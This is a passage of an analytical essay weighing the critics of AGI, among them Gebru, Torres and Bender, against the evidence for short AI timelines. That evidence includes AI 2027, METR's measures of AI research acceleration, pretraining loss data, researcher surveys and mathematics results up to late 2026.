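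The comparison helps explain why AGI grips people, and why they can move from hope to dread without giving up their other beliefs about it. Thelot draws a stronger conclusion in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. He writes that the AI apocalypse is no different from earlier prophecies, and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties".

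That inference doesn't work. The long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to start out doubting anyone who announces the end of the world. But in the 1950s, people who warned that fire from the sky might destroy civilisation also sounded like the Book of Revelation, and hydrogen bombs were real. Torres's own fears sound apocalyptic too. In the interview with Sirius, Torres wondered whether global civilisation would survive climate change, and asked how anyone could hold AI conferences in a world that was falling apart. Torres would rightly expect a sceptic to look at the climatology before dismissing these fears as an end-times belief.

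The same method can be applied to the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their talk of millenarianism, the belief that a perfect age is coming, to Christian and political arguments of the early and mid twentieth century. Even if that history is correct, it doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong.

### Does it matter where the idea came from?

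Galton introduced both the statistical idea of correlation and the word "eugenics". Researchers use correlation every day, including those who measure racial bias in software, and his views on breeding don't make their results any less sound. Likewise, a forecast of AGI is no less sound for having come from an ideology.

Gebru and Torres could answer that they never claimed otherwise. They ask why the AI field treats AGI as an obvious goal, and the goal's origins are the right thing to study to answer that. If the goal came from a movement with contempt for many of the people AGI is now supposed to benefit, those people are entitled to ask for a say in it. But it is a mistake to take this history as proof that AGI isn't coming.

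The origins of a belief can still weaken the case for it if they show that the believer would have held it whatever the evidence. A critic could test this by checking whether forecasters changed their dates when the technology did better or worse than they expected. If they never did, that would support the comparison with religion. *The TESCREAL bundle* contains no such check, and the history it presents can't replace one.

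### Do these people share one creed?

Brennan accuses Torres of writing as though anyone who believes one of the seven ideologies believes the other six. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets. Brennan also defines longtermism more mildly than Torres does, as the view that our effect on the far future is one of the most important considerations in ethics. A person can hold that view and still care a great deal about malaria. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly warn in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

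The sharpest disagreement inside the bundle is over whether to build AGI at all. Yudkowsky thinks that with present knowledge it would wipe out humanity, and he wants to halt AI research indefinitely. Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be to blame for the deaths of the sick and starving. Torres replies that the two camps want the same future of digital minds spread through space, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. That may be true of these two men, but because they disagree about the risk, they want governments to do different things this year. According to Brennan, Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Andreessen's.

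Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanists, also pressed Torres about the variety among them. Torres agreed that transhumanists vary, and said the term should capture the techno-utopian vision that came out of these movements and point to its worst aspects, which Torres said had become the most influential. Torres cited James Hughes, a democratic socialist and transhumanist, as an exception, but said he had far less influence than Bostrom. Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh have since disputed the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

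This reply is reasonable, but it turns TESCREAL into a name for the worst and most powerful part of the bundle, so the term can no longer describe everyone who goes to the same conferences.

Brennan does find the concept useful for outsiders. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice how much they agree on, such as voting and equality before the law. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise share assumptions that neither usually states, and Brennan lists among them that "the future is going to get very strange very quickly". Gebru and Torres's argument about timelines requires only that people in the bundle absorb a common expectation of rapid change from those around them, even if they disagree about immortality or space travel. Brennan thinks there is such an expectation, which is an important concession.

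### People who came from outside

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, both began warning in 2023 that machines might soon surpass people. Gebru says neither had belonged to the bundle. She knew Bengio well because his brother was her manager, and she recalls that ten years earlier researchers like him did not take Musk's talk of dangerous AI seriously. She attributes the change to people they knew. She says Bengio talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and "all of a sudden" became a doomer, and that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI.

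People do pick up beliefs from friends and students, but if everyone who comes to expect AGI counts as a convert, no outsider's opinion could count against the theory. Torres's memories also make this explanation harder to accept. When Torres was active in the movement, its members tried and failed to convince people such as Hinton and Bengio that superintelligence mattered. The ideology already had books, institutes and wealthy donors, but there was nothing like ChatGPT yet.

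Gebru would add that the ideology lacked power. She says its believers were on the fringe of AI research ten years earlier, and by 2023 they were paying for much of it. Money can change what a field talks about, so the timing doesn't prove that Hinton and Bengio were responding to the technology. But because of the timing, readers have to consider that possibility and look at their reasons.

Torres has also made a forecast, which Bender and Gebru avoid. In October 2023 Torres told Sirius that the Singularity would probably never happen and offered to bet against Kurzweil's date of 2045. Torres cited climate change and said there was "no obvious path" from systems like ChatGPT to AGI, but added that this was outside their expertise. The claim about ChatGPT concerns what language models can become, and does not depend on the argument about Julian Huxley.

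## Whether there is evidence for short timelines

Torres saw "no obvious path" from ChatGPT to AGI. The fullest argument for that view comes from Bender, and it is older than ChatGPT.

### Form without meaning

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller introduced the octopus that taps an undersea cable in their 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between the form of an expression, its marks or sounds, and what the speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus has only had access to form, but it can manage small talk because small talk follows patterns. When one islander invents a coconut catapult, sends the other instructions for building it, and asks how it went, the octopus can't work out what would happen because it has never encountered coconuts or rope.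 It may still get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because the islander will interpret the reply as meaningful. A reply like that wouldn't help an islander who asks how to fight off a bear.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. Bender's lecture slides on the paper compare this with babies, who need interaction and don't learn a language from television or radio alone. The paper also imagines a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub that never sees what a program does when it runs. If asked to run a program, the model would fail because, like the octopus, it has learned only from form.

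In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned that a high test score need not be progress towards understanding, because language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". One study they cite, by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao in 2019, examined BERT, a Google language model that had scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that BERT was relying on words such as "not", which appeared more often in correct answers. When they rebalanced the test so that these words no longer gave away the answer, BERT did no better than guessing.

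By 2024 Bender was making a much stronger claim. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random.

### The critics read "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The company automates its own programming, then its own research, and has superintelligence before the end of 2027. They called 2027 their most likely year and put their median dates somewhat later. They also asked critics to publish their disagreements so that people could check years later who had been right.

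Bender and Hanna (2025) turned the invitation down in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast recorded 18 days later. "We're gonna ridicule them," Bender said. They called the scenario science fiction, but some of their objections were serious. Hanna asked where the authors got their figure for the computing power behind OpenBrain's first big model, 150 times their estimate for GPT-4. Hanna, who studies protest, also pointed out that a march of 10,000 people, which the authors present as a landmark, is not very big for Washington. A listener noticed that the word "union" never appears in a story about machines taking people's jobs. Bender objected that the authors seemed to think a computer science degree teaches only programming syntax, not testing or algorithm design.

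Their most important disagreement with the scenario is over a footnote. According to the footnote, readers who dislike the word "understands" can replace it with "behaves as if it understands" without changing the story. Bender disagreed, because people who take the output at face value are in a very different position from people who know that it is synthetic text. She is right about that difference, but the scenario is about whether software can do a researcher's job, and whether code passes its tests doesn't depend on what people believe about the software that wrote it.

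Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events. They found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 that August. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, but they had published them in advance and anyone can redo the calculations. The predictions were too optimistic, which is a different fault from being "completely made up", as Hanna had described rationalists' numbers in general.

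The forecasters may well have absorbed their interest in AGI from the movements Gebru and Torres describe, but they have also changed their dates in response to events, which is a fair test of whether a forecast rests on faith or evidence. The scenario had shown coding fully automated in 2027, as the most likely course rather than the median one. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers, was late 2029. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to the earlier date of mid-2028.

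### What the forecasters measure

Much of that evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure, the "time horizon", is how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time people take to do it. METR estimates this by timing people on a large set of tasks and giving the same tasks to AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year.

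Forecasters still have to decide what task length would show that an AI can do a working programmer's job. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that this gives the method "huge weaknesses", and that perhaps no finite length would be enough. They have since put more weight on estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

Those estimates jumped in November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have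 been without AI assistance. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a figure by November.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much, and they used several methods to reach that date. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

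| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The pace stays above its historical rate |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 | Automation keeps spreading at the same rate |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 | The workers judge this correctly |
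| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match today's 1.7 | February 2027 | The 1.7 is right |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share so much of their data. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest single source, and it covers one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. With the same 80% share, AI then accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. Gebru's demand that people who announce self-improving AI publish data and code applies here because, although METR is independent, outsiders can't check most of what persuaded it.

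The recent speedup in Anthropic's progress may also have an explanation that doesn't require AI to have done the research. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025, perhaps because the company got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this reading, since it attributes most of the recent acceleration across the industry to reasoning models. A one-off gain from a new training method would be weak support for a forecast that depends on AI improving AI.

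### A sudden fall in prediction error

On November 22 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after initial training alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly harnesses an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He and Bender roughly agree about what the initial training consists of, but they disagree about whether it can produce anything worth calling intelligence.

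Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of training. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to each piece of a word that actually comes next, so lower is better. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right continuation had been rising by about 2% a year and then began rising by about 17% a year.

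OpenAI may only have been catching up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep part of the line will soon flatten. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the steepness is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that the sample of code was small.

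Loss is also a loose guide to what models can do. Mowshowitz observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that this can happen because loss doesn't account for the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of ability show no such break. METR's researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The loss data are a reason to expect better models soon, but they don't show when AGI will arrive.

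### What researchers expect

Surveys reach people outside the forecasting groups and the big laboratories. The largest of the older ones is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), by the research group AI Impacts. It was conducted in autumn 2023 and covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier the date had been 2060.

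The 13-year shift came soon after ChatGPT, and it is hard to attribute to ideology in so large a group. But 2047 is not a short timeline. The answers are also unstable. When the researchers were asked about machines taking over every occupation, rather than every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The questions are nearly the same but the answers are 69 years apart, so neither date is strong evidence.

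A survey by AAAI, the main international society for AI research, offers Bender and Hanna more support. In its March 2025 report, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence against expecting AGI from bigger versions of the same models, but weaker evidence against forecasters who also expect new methods. The answers also predate nearly everything discussed below.

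### The record up to December 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its top level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way.

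These results rule out several of the critics' claims. The comparison of language models to a Magic 8 Ball can't account for millions of lines of valid proof. Gebru's complaint that test questions leak into training data is a good reason to doubt many scores, but leakage can't explain a proof that did not exist before. In 2020, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. That same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples.

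Their deeper argument, about learning from form alone, holds up better, partly because it applies less well to current systems. Bender and Koller conceded that Java code with tests that show what a program should output could give a learner some access to meaning. Companies now train models by having them attempt mathematics and programming problems and rewarding the answers that a computer confirms. One can accept Bender and Koller's whole argument and still expect a system trained this way to become very capable.

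Paid work is a harder test than mathematics, and the results support the sceptics much more. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded them by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

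METR found a similar weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America, one task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the podcast, Hanna had mocked the idea of "research taste" as a misunderstanding of how research happens. Models still fall short in this skill, whatever it is called, and the forecast for 2027 requires them to acquire it within about a year.

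### What the parrot's authors meant

If "stochastic parrot" meant "a program that can't do anything difficult", the description has proved wrong. Some of the paper's authors deny that they meant anything so broad. Bender and Margaret Mitchell each published an essay about the phrase on Medium in 2026. Bender's appeared under the heading "frequently unasked questions", and the title of Mitchell's begins "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot".

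Salvaggio (2026), who writes about AI and culture, went through the original passage sentence by sentence. He interprets the paper as describing what a language model's text is grounded in, and as making no claim about whole products, which now combine a model with many other systems. A model that can look up a timetable will give you the correct answer about whether your train has left. Salvaggio thinks this makes the model more useful but changes little about meaning, because the timetable is just more text for it to respond to.

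"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) states that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio finds this the hardest of the paper's claims to believe, because an entire industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

On the narrower reading, the phrase "stochastic parrot" is defensible but has no bearing on timelines. If a system can be a parrot and still get every answer right, we can't use the label to predict when it will be able to do a chemist's job. The phrase is then only a claim about responsibility, that nobody means anything by the text until a person or a company stands behind it. That matters to a patient reading a machine's advice in 2026, and would matter just as much if AGI arrived next year.

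### From tasks to AGI

The dispute about evidence is over how much success at tasks reveals about the distance to AGI. If AGI is a system able to do most intellectual work, then each kind of work that models master is some progress towards it. But models have improved fastest on tasks that a computer can mark, such as proofs, because companies can train on those directly. A decision about which research to pursue may take years to turn out well or badly, and no one can repeat it a million times overnight. The Riemann proof is therefore excellent evidence of models' ability in mathematics, but much weaker evidence of their ability to manage a laboratory.

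This is a stronger argument for scepticism than the octopus thought experiment because it makes a testable prediction. Gains should stay large where answers are easy to check and small elsewhere. So far the evidence is mixed. Models remain below Epoch's standard, but they reach 82% of it, so they have learned something about open-ended work.

Lifland and colleagues have at least answered the charge of vagueness. They don't need an agreed definition of AGI to predict that a company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones. But no company will run that comparison, and a company might have reasons to exaggerate. The forecast also assumes no major slowdown, which could become an excuse. Several chief executives called for a slowdown in September, and if 2027 passes uneventfully, people will argue about whether they slowed down enough to count. Lifland and colleagues could address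 this by saying now how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

Even so, Lifland and colleagues made a forecast that can be tested, and they defined in advance what they were predicting. They will have been wrong if, at the end of 2027, the companies are still developing AI at full speed and still need their human researchers. Bender and Hanna have not offered a comparable test of their own view.
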